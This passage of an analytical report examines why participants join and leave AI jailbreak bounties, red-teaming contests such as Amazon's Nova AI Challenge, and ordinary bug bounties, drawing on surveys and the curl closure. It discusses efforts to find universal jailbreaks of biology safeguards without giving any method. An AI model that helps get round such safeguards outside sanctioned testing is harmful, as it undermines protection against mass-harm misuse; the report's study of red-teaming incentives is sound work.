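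A person who gets the model to answer nine of the ten questions may also earn nothing, even though they did skilled work and learned something about the safeguard. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that the goal of Anthropic's first bounty was a single universal jailbreak, because one that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown a worrying gap in the protection.

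Anthropic and OpenAI can both now pay for partial success. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. OpenAI may pay smaller amounts at its discretion, so participants can't count on them. The $10,000 prize in OpenAI's 2025 bounties was a firmer promise because it gave teams without a universal jailbreak a specific lower target.

Rewarding only the first winner can also discourage other participants. In OpenAI's first three bounties, one success would have removed everyone else's main reason to continue. Anthropic's standing programme pays for each novel universal jailbreak, so participants still have a reason to search after someone else succeeds. This costs the developer more if its safeguard is weak, but in that case it needs the reports.

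### What vetting and secrecy do to the field

Vetting is easier to justify for biology than for most red-teaming, because a successful attack can produce information that helps someone cause mass harm. Vetting can also make each departure matter more. Suppose an open bounty attracts 300 people who each have a 0.2 per cent chance of finding a universal jailbreak, and a vetted one admits 30 who each have a 2 per cent chance. If they work independently, each group has about a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one, but losing one person lowers the vetted group's chance about ten times as much.

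If ten people leave each group, the open group's chance drops to 44 per cent and the vetted group's to 33 per cent. The sponsor of a vetted programme therefore has more reason to learn why individuals stop, and can more easily ask them.

The example assumes that vetting selects for skill. OpenAI asks applicants for their affiliation and experience, which are better evidence of professional standing than of skill at jailbreaking. The leading participant in Gray Swan's early contests was a lawyer, who might not have looked promising on such a form. An organiser could instead admit people who had done well in an open contest on harmless questions, whatever their profession.

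Non-disclosure agreements remove some of the rewards that bring people back to other contests. Anthropic lets participants say they belong to its programme, but they can't name other participants, and they need its permission to describe a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. OpenAI's agreement for the GPT-5.5 bounty covers all prompts, model responses, findings and communications. Contests with these terms offer little to people who want to build a public reputation, and people who enjoy the company of other participants may get less of it than on Gray Swan's Discord channel.

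When results are secret, entrants also have only their own experience to judge their chances by, whether they are overconfident or underconfident. Someone who failed in one bounty would probably be more willing to return after learning that another person had succeeded in 20 hours, and less willing after learning that 200 people had failed.

But secrecy may reduce the copying of templates common in open contests. If participants can't share their methods, more of them may develop their own, and later rounds may contain fewer duplicate attacks. The sponsor could check this by comparing the share of duplicate reports in its private and public programmes.

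### When nobody wins

A bounty without a winner may mean that the safeguard is strong, or that too few capable people tried hard enough. The total number of hours narrows this down only a little. If participants find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, then:

chance of finding none = e^(−rate per hour × hours)

If participants found universal jailbreaks at a rate of one per 1,000 hours, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours would be about 5 per cent. Anthropic's first bounty is therefore good evidence that its participants were not finding them faster than that. However, if only a tenth of the hours came from people with the necessary skill, the calculation should use 300 hours, and the result would rule out only rates above one per 100 skilled hours. A determined attacker could work 100 hours in a few weeks.

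The public challenge shows how little can be concluded from one round without a winner. Nobody has published how long its participants worked, but if they also averaged 16 hours each, they spent about 5,400 hours in total. If the true rate was one universal jailbreak per 5,400 hours, a 3,000-hour bounty would end without a winner about 57 per cent of the time. The two results are therefore compatible even if the safeguard and the participants were equally good both times. The safeguard, the questions and the participants had all changed, so the later success doesn't prove that the earlier participants were weak.

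The most useful additional figure would be how far each participant got. If 40 people had gotten the model to answer eight of the ten questions, the participants would clearly have been capable and the safeguard close to failing. If most had gotten no answers and stopped after an hour, the absence of a winner would mean much less. A developer can publish these figures without revealing any method of attack.

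Even then, a low score could reflect either weak participants or a strong safeguard. Keeping an old target in the bounty would help distinguish between these explanations, as it would in a contest series. But participants would need a guaranteed payment for attacking the old target, since doing so would leave them less time to compete for the main prize.

A developer can make a prize harder to win simply by making its system refuse more requests, so the rate of mistaken refusals matters too. The Decoder (2025) reports that the classifiers flagged an additional 0.38 per cent of harmless requests and needed 23.7 per cent more computing power. Anyone comparing two bounties would need these figures for both systems.

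### OpenAI's higher security rewards

On 2 November 2026 OpenAI raised the rewards in its security bug bounty, which covers vulnerabilities in products such as ChatGPT and Codex and is separate from the biology programme. According to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws rose more than fourfold on average. The new terms also apply to reports awaiting payment, and OpenAI will pay the difference to people it had paid in the previous 30 days.

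Some of the new money is paid as bonuses for well-documented reports, flaws in priority areas and loyalty to the programme. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives an example in which these bonuses raise a $100,000 reward to $171,925. The bonus for a recent feature multiplies the reward by 1.30 and the one for report quality by 1.15, so the remaining multiplier, for the highest level of loyalty, is 1.15. A long-standing participant can therefore earn 15 per cent more than a newcomer for the same report. This is the only offer described here that explicitly pays people for coming back.

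In another of OpenAI's examples, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over an account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577. Applying the same three multipliers to the new $30,000 maximum for critical flaws gives almost exactly that figure, and the loyalty multiplier accounts for about $6,700 of it. Both examples are illustrations, and OpenAI has not reported paying either amount.

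Clubic reports that OpenAI wants to encourage discoveries that improve security and emphasised demonstrations its staff can reproduce, which help them understand and fix a flaw sooner. *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* (Hale, 2026) connects the increase to growing concern about attacks that use AI. Punto Informatico's explanation, which OpenAI did not give, is that the company's rewards had been low compared with those of its competitors.

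The results aren't known yet, but an earlier increase offers a weak hint. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025), OpenAI had rewarded 209 submissions since April 2023, or about nine a month, when it raised its top reward to $100,000 in March 2025. A year later, Infosecurity Magazine put the total at 409, which works out to about 17 a month after the increase. But OpenAI also released many products that year, and AI tools made bug hunting easier, so the count might have grown without higher rewards. Google's 2024 increase had its clearest effect on the most valuable bugs, and OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown that would show whether its own increase did the same.

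OpenAI introduced the loyalty bonus on the same day as the much larger rise in basic rewards, so it will be difficult to tell whether the bonus works. The company could compare researchers just above and just below the threshold for a higher loyalty level. If those above it submitted noticeably more reports in the following months, the bonus would be a plausible cause.

### Paying teams in advance

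Alongside the higher rewards, OpenAI announced a security sprint in which researchers from Cathedral Systems will work with OpenAI staff (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). A sponsor that chooses its testers this way doesn't have to rely on enough skilled people being willing to spend time trying to win a prize they might not get.

Amazon has done this on a larger scale with university teams. For the first Nova AI Challenge, in 2025, it selected five teams to build programs that attack AI coding assistants and five to build assistants that resist them. Amazon Science's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI* (2025) says that each team received $250,000 in sponsorship, along with computing credits. The best attacking and defending teams each won a further $250,000, and the two runners-up won $100,000 each.

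The teams met in three tournaments before the finals. In each tournament, every attacker held 200 conversations with every defender, 5,000 in all. Sahai, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report in *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* that teams stayed highly engaged throughout and that all ten published papers on their work. A team that performed badly still had its funding and presumably had to continue, so this is weak evidence of how unfunded participants would behave.

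The figures below, calculated from the published results of two of the tournaments, show how a repeated contest can change when defenders learn from earlier attacks. An attacker's overall score is its success rate, reduced if its successful attacks were too similar.

| | Second tournament | Third tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,615 | 1,217 |
| Average overall score of the five attackers | 31% | 25% |
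| Best attacker's overall score | 36% | 56% |
| Best attacker's share of all successes | 23% | 46% |

Total successes fell by a quarter. Successes by the four lower-ranked attackers fell by nearly half, but the best attacker made up much of the loss. Amazon removed the teams' names from the results, so it isn't clear whether the same team led both tournaments. No team had left and the number of conversations was the same, but the third tournament would have looked far less productive without its best team.

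Sahai and colleagues attribute large swings in the rankings to defenders training on the attacks from the previous tournament. Attackers who succeeded more often gave defenders more examples to learn from, so teams had a reason to save their best methods for later. The researchers suggest holding tournaments more often, or continuously, and ranking teams on a weighted average of their results. A developer who repairs flaws between rounds of a bounty could create the same incentive if participants expect the reward to rise.

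Attackers said they learned too little about each defender's weaknesses from 200 conversations, so Amazon added 200 unscored practice conversations starting with the second tournament. Similar practice in a jailbreak bounty might keep people from giving up before they understand the target.

A second edition, on AI agents that carry out longer programming tasks, began with a training camp in February 2026. Amazon again funded ten teams on the same terms. Amazon Science's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge returns with Nova Forge access for competing teams* (2026) describes them as two returning champions and eight new teams, but at least two of those eight came from universities that had competed before. The Czech Technical University's team had been runner-up in 2025, as one of the university's institutes confirms (CIIRC CTU, 2026). NOVA University Lisbon had been runner-up among the attackers and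 returned with a team of defenders.

All four universities that won prizes in 2025 therefore took part again. If Amazon is right that the other six teams are new, none of the six universities that won nothing returned. This may not show that winning brings people back, because Amazon decided who could return. Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2026) quotes a faculty adviser saying that his team's proposal was one of hundreds. Teams that won nothing in 2025 may have applied and lost to stronger proposals. Students may also have left the teams that returned.

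It is too early to tell whether the returning universities did better than the newcomers in the second edition. ACL's *Call for Proposals* (2025) said the contest would run until October 2026, but Amazon Science's later schedule puts the finals in November and the winners' announcement in December.

Amazon funds teams in advance, and sponsorship and prizes for the attacking side of one edition of its contest come to $1.6 million before computing credits. That would pay for 32 universal jailbreaks at OpenAI's current rate, and a bounty sponsor pays almost nothing if nobody succeeds. But Amazon also gets research papers and automated attack programs to study, and the funded teams keep working when successes become rare, which is when people competing only for a prize have the most reason to stop.

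## Why participants leave and why organisers stop: surveys and case reports

People who compete for a prize or bounty, unlike funded teams, can stop whenever they like. Contest records show at best that someone left. Participants can give their reasons in surveys, but nearly all surveys cover people who look for bugs in ordinary software. Organisers sometimes stop too, as the open-source project curl did in January 2026, when it ended the bounty for its widely used data-transfer tool after a flood of AI-written reports.

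### What bug hunters want

*Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) reports three connected studies. In the first, 56 hunters listed everything that affected their participation, and the researchers condensed the answers into 54 factors. In the second, 159 hunters rated each factor's importance on a seven-point scale. In the third, the researchers interviewed 24 people for an average of 43 minutes each.

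To rank the factors, they looked at which of two factors each person rated higher, and estimated a "worth" for every factor so that:

chance that a hunter rates A above B = worth of A ÷ (worth of A + worth of B)

Money ranked first among ten benefits of bug hunting, with a worth of 0.191, and learning ranked second, with 0.170. In the model, these values mean that a hunter has only about a 53 per cent chance of rating money above learning. Enjoyment ranked third. Reputation ranked second to last, with 0.048, so a hunter has about an 80 per cent chance of rating money above it. But the average rating for reputation was 5.4 out of 7, between "moderately" and "very" important, so an organiser shouldn't conclude that hunters would happily do without it.

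In a 2019 survey by the bounty platform HackerOne, by contrast, about 40 per cent of respondents took part to learn and build a career, 14 per cent for money and 13 per cent for fun, according to *Making Markets for Information Security* (2022). The sample was not representative. The question format may also matter, because someone who values both money and learning can score both highly on a rating scale but has to pick one if the survey allows only a single answer. *From breakers to builders* (2025), a study of 386 security professionals, found that curiosity and exposure to the subject shaped their attitudes to bug hunting. It measured intentions rather than actual participation.

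Hunters' behaviour doesn't always match the reasons they give. They rank money first, yet Sridhar and Ng estimated that higher rewards bring in few extra valid reports. They also ranked a programme's age 13th out of 15 reasons for choosing it, although older programmes receive fewer reports. In interviews, 11 of the 24 hunters said they used age to guess how thoroughly others had already searched, so age can affect their choices even if they don't care about it for its own sake.

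Eight interviewees told Akgul and colleagues that something mattered more to them than money. One looked for programmes that paid nothing, because bugs there were easier to find.

### Reasons for choosing a programme and for quitting one

The table compares what hunters look for in a programme with what they complain about after joining. The ranks come from the 159 ratings.

| Issue | Rank among 15 reasons for choosing | Rank among 16 complaints | What an organiser can do |
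|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of reply | Not rated | 1st | Hire reviewers or send regular updates |
| Disputed severity or reward | Not rated | 2nd | Publish examples of past payments |
| Scope | 1st (how much hunters may test) | 3rd (unclear limits) | Open more systems and define the limits |
| Duplicates | Joint 9th (how crowded the programme is) | 5th | Fix reported flaws sooner |
| Difficulty of finding bugs | Not rated | 7th | Add new targets |
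| Pay | 2nd (expected reward) and 3rd (reward rules) | Part of disputed rewards | Raise rewards |

Pay and scope attract participants, but their worst complaints are about how organisers treat them afterwards. An organiser who raises rewards but leaves reports unanswered for months might therefore recruit participants and then lose them.

However, these complaints are not necessarily reasons for quitting. Akgul and colleagues asked the first 56 hunters a separate question about what made them stop working on a programme, but merged the answers with the general complaints because the two overlapped so much. The 159 hunters then rated how serious each problem was for them, which doesn't show whether it had ever made them leave.

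The survey also mostly reached people who had stayed. The researchers recruited the second group largely by messaging 586 people who had a public bug report from the first half of 2020, so few people who had quit earlier would have received the message. The survey could therefore rank the reasons for leaving in the wrong order. Suppose that 100 people join a programme, 40 leave because they can't find any more bugs, 20 leave because of slow replies, and 40 stay. If 30 of those who stay complain about slow replies and five about the difficulty of finding bugs, a survey of them would rank slow replies far ahead, although twice as many people had left because of the difficulty. A sponsor relying on this survey could hire more reviewers to speed up replies when it needed a new target for participants to search.

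At least one hunter interviewed gave up on a social media company's website after its automated firewall kept blocking the test accounts. Two others said they might not report a possible bug if they expected an argument about whether it was in scope. The organiser would then lose the finding even though the hunter was still taking part, so the loss would not show up in a count of active accounts.

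Some of the remedies are simple, such as replying to hunters and keeping them updated. Five interviewees had dealt with managers who never replied, while four said they could accept late payment as long as they got updates. Sixteen had disagreed with a manager's assessment of a bug, eight thought managers misunderstood reports, and five suspected companies of cheating hunters to avoid paying. Clear rules and examples would help with the misunderstandings, but a hunter who suspects cheating may want someone independent to decide. The platforms offer mediation, which five interviewees described positively. Eight described it negatively, partly because the companies in these disputes are the platforms' paying customers.

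Duplicate reports are harder to eliminate. Six interviewees blamed them on organisers taking too long to fix known bugs. Four said that seeing the original report, even without a reward, would reassure them that somebody else had found the bug first.

Higher pay affects hunters differently depending on what they expect to find. Three interviewees who specialised in serious bugs wanted large rewards for them. Three others looked mainly at the rewards for minor and medium bugs, because they thought they were unlikely to find anything worse. Raising only the top prize, as AI developers have done in several jailbreak bounties, would do little to keep hunters like the second three.

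A badly handled dispute could also push a skilled hunter towards other buyers. One interviewee said exploiting bugs becomes more tempting when an organiser is frustrating to deal with. Wang and colleagues note that brokers who buy flaws for use in attacks tend to offer far more than bounties do, often by orders of magnitude, but want only a narrow selection of bugs. Few hunters could sell to them, and those who could are probably among the most valuable.

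### Barriers for newcomers

Surveys of established hunters contain little information about people who tried the work briefly. Fulton, Katcher and colleagues (2023) came closer to studying this group in *Vulnerability Discovery for All*. In the first half of 2021, they interviewed 16 people from marginalised groups in the United States, Canada and Europe who worked in security research or were trying to get into it.

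Five people were put off because they didn't know whether anyone would acknowledge their bugs. One joined a bounty and concluded that the company didn't want to pay, because it reclassified the finding as informational after offering a reward. Five said they couldn't easily afford training, and five had to learn in their own time. An unpaid week of searching is harder on such people than on someone with a good salary and an established position in the field.

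Eight participants also described sexism directed at themselves or someone close to them, and three described racism. One woman, who had started in the early days of the internet, withdrew from the wider security community because of how people treated her. Three participants used anonymous usernames to avoid discrimination. Good mentors made a large difference, but they were hard to find for people who didn't already have a job in security.

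Sixteen interviews can't show how common any of this is, and the study included only people who had got far enough into the field to have a CV or web page showing their credentials. But the interviews do show that a contest can lose people for reasons other than its prizes. One participant got stuck at the start of a hacking competition because its instructions assumed she knew about SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. AI contests are easier for beginners in one respect, because many attacks need only ordinary language.

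Newcomers also need examples to learn from. Eighteen of the 24 people interviewed by Akgul and colleagues learned by reading reports of bugs others had found. Yet hunters ranked permission to publish joint 11th among their reasons for choosing a programme. A company that keeps its reports secret may therefore lose few participants but leave future hunters with less to learn from. Telang and Hydari (2025), in *Balancing Secrecy and Transparency in Bug Bounty Programs*, argue for mandatory disclosure standards and stronger government oversight, mainly because secrecy can delay repairs and leave users uninformed. They present no new evidence on why hunters quit, but a common standard would also address the shortage of examples, which companies have little reason to fix individually because each gains little by publishing alone.

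### What is known about people who attack AI models

In interviews, AI red-teamers emphasised curiosity more than bug hunters did in surveys. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed dozens of people who try to make language models fail. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) quotes their summary of the primary motives: curiosity, fun and concern, as well as professional and social reasons. Money isn't listed, although professional reasons could include it. The interviews took place before Gray Swan's prize series began, when there was much less money to win.

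*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with people who study or practise red-teaming, some of whom became interested in it by entering a competition. Others wanted to fill technical gaps, or had to check models against the European Union's AI Act. These are reasons for starting, but nobody appears to have published a survey asking AI contest entrants why they stopped.

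An organiser could cheaply survey everyone who entered one round and skipped the next, paying them a small sum to answer. The most useful question would be whether they lacked time, disliked the rules or had run out of ideas. If most had run out of ideas, new scenarios would probably achieve more than better prizes.

Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard Entertainment, is one participant who stayed. Forbes' *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude, GPT-5* reports that he competed in more than 1,000 challenges on Gray Swan's platform in almost a year and earned $10,000, which is less than $10 per challenge (presumably a single task). He started for fun, partly because he was sceptical of AI and found it amusing to watch a model fail. Later he came to think the testing was important, because anyone can now use a powerful model.

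His motives changed while he was competing, which a one-time survey would miss. He also had a salary, like the four bug hunters who told Akgul and colleagues that they kept full-time jobs for financial stability. But he is one person, and a reporter writing about Gray Swan is much more likely to meet an enthusiastic regular than someone who entered twice and lost interest.

### How AI-written reports overload a bounty

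Running a bounty was hard work even before AI-written reports became common. *The platformization of cybersecurity* draws on interviews with 13 bounty managers, conducted before its submission in September 2024. The managers had to attract good hackers, deal with large numbers of reports, find the colleague responsible for each affected system, and negotiate with hackers over when to publish. Some of the silences that hackers take for indifference may occur while managers are looking for the right colleague. The managers were still positive about the work, though some hackers behaved badly towards them.

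AI then made reports much faster to write. Suppose a carelessly written report has a 1 per cent chance of earning $500, so it is worth $5 on average. If it takes two hours to write by hand, the sender makes $2.50 an hour and probably has better uses for the time. If an AI tool produces it in five minutes, the sender makes $60 an hour. Most of the work created by the 99 in 100 reports that earn nothing falls on the organiser's reviewers, who have to read them.

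The invented figures below show what this can do to a bounty whose reviewers can check 30 reports a week, in order of arrival.

| | Before AI tools | After AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Reports arriving each week | 20 | 100 |
| Valid reports among them | 4 | 6 |
| Valid share | 20% | 6% |
| Valid reports confirmed each week | 4 | 1.8 |
| Unread reports after four weeks | 0 | 280 |
| Wait for a new report | Under a week | Over nine weeks |

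Hunters now submit 50 per cent more valid reports, but the organiser confirms 55 per cent fewer. A skilled hunter waits more than two months for an answer. Meanwhile, the flaw stays unfixed, so others can spend days finding it again and earn nothing. A hunter who takes an extra week to confirm a bug may also lose the reward to someone who submitted an unchecked AI-written report first. Hurried reviewers will probably misjudge severity more often. The flood of reports therefore worsens three of the five problems that hunters already ranked highest.

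Curl's maintainers faced this kind of overload. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads the project, told the Swedish electronics news site etn.se (*cURL removes bug bounties*) that AI-written and other bad reports had been increasing and that the team had to slow the flood "in order not to drown". According to the article, the vast majority of AI-generated reports to curl are pure nonsense, but the maintainers still had to spend a lot of time establishing that.

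Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. In a public notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to find and make up problems in bad faith. It also refuses to help researchers claim rewards for curl bugs from anyone else. It still welcomes valid reports and, according to an anonymous account on the site CoClaw, returned to HackerOne in February to receive them, without a bounty.

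The problem extends beyond open-source projects. TechNadu's *Bug Bounty Programs*, citing Bugcrowd's security chief, Nicholas McKenzie, describes low-quality AI submissions as a major burden on the engineers who sort them. Bugcrowd sells help with this problem, so it has a reason to stress how serious it is.

These cases show that the overload can be bad enough to end a bounty, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens. A closure makes news, especially when a well-known maintainer announces it, while a project that receives a few good AI-assisted reports each month does not.

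### Keeping out bad reports without losing good hunters

Withdrawing the money works best if people who send careless reports care about it more than skilled hunters do. Learning and enjoyment rank almost as high as pay in the bug hunter survey, so skilled hunters may keep reporting to curl without pay. Employees in the HCL experiment also kept submitting ideas after their rewards ended. But their effort on each idea may have fallen, and bug hunters can easily move to a programme that still pays. Curl's maintainers could judge the result by comparing valid reports from before and after January 2026, especially reports of bugs that took a lot of work to find. A fall in total reports would be a poor test because the project wanted fewer of them.

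A refundable deposit would separate the two groups more precisely. With a $10 deposit, returned only for valid reports, the careless sender in the earlier example would lose an average of about $4.90 per report. A hunter who is right 80 per cent of the time would lose an average of only $2 from an expected reward of $400. But the deposit could also deter honest beginners, who are unsure of their findings and may have little money.

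Bugcrowd instead verifies hunters' identities, scores their reputations and selects people according to how much risk the customer will accept. This spares reviewers a lot of reading but makes it harder for new hunters to enter. Nine of the hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed said organisers don't take people without a reputation seriously, and a hunter needs accepted reports to earn one. If many programmes respond to AI-written reports this way, they may keep their veterans but gradually run short of people to replace them.

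Extra entries are less of a risk to most AI red-teaming contests, because a program judges each attempt and the organiser mainly needs more computing time. The risk is greater when people have to read every entry, as in the GSMA's contest, or when experts have to assess long answers about biology for a jailbreak bounty.

### AI tools in skilled hands

The same tools also help people find real flaws. *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a collection of posts about the closure, includes Stenberg's estimate that more than a hundred AI-assisted reports had led to fixes in curl. Joshua Rogers, a bug hunter known for his use of AI, told etn.se that ending the rewards was a great idea, so at least one productive user of these tools seems willing to forgo curl's rewards.

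Organisers can receive a hundred good reports and a flood of nonsense at the same time. AI tools make it easier for anybody to produce a plausible report, but someone still has to check whether the bug exists. Skilled hunters can do that before submitting, but beginners often can't. Most of the new participants may therefore be people whose reports need the most checking, even as experienced hunters become more productive.

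Evidence for that second effect is suggestive at best. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) describes researchers who use AI to explore targets and recognise patterns faster, but the company earns money from their work and wants customers to value it. Google's bug counts also grew in 2025, but Wang and colleagues can't separate the effect of AI tools from that of other changes.

Organisers can use the tools too. In May 2026 Stenberg wrote that Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to its latest model through the Linux Foundation. A project that runs such a model on its own code can find and fix many flaws before outsiders with similar models claim rewards for them. Outside hunters would then have to find flaws that the model missed, which takes more skill, and beginners would have fewer easy ones to learn on.
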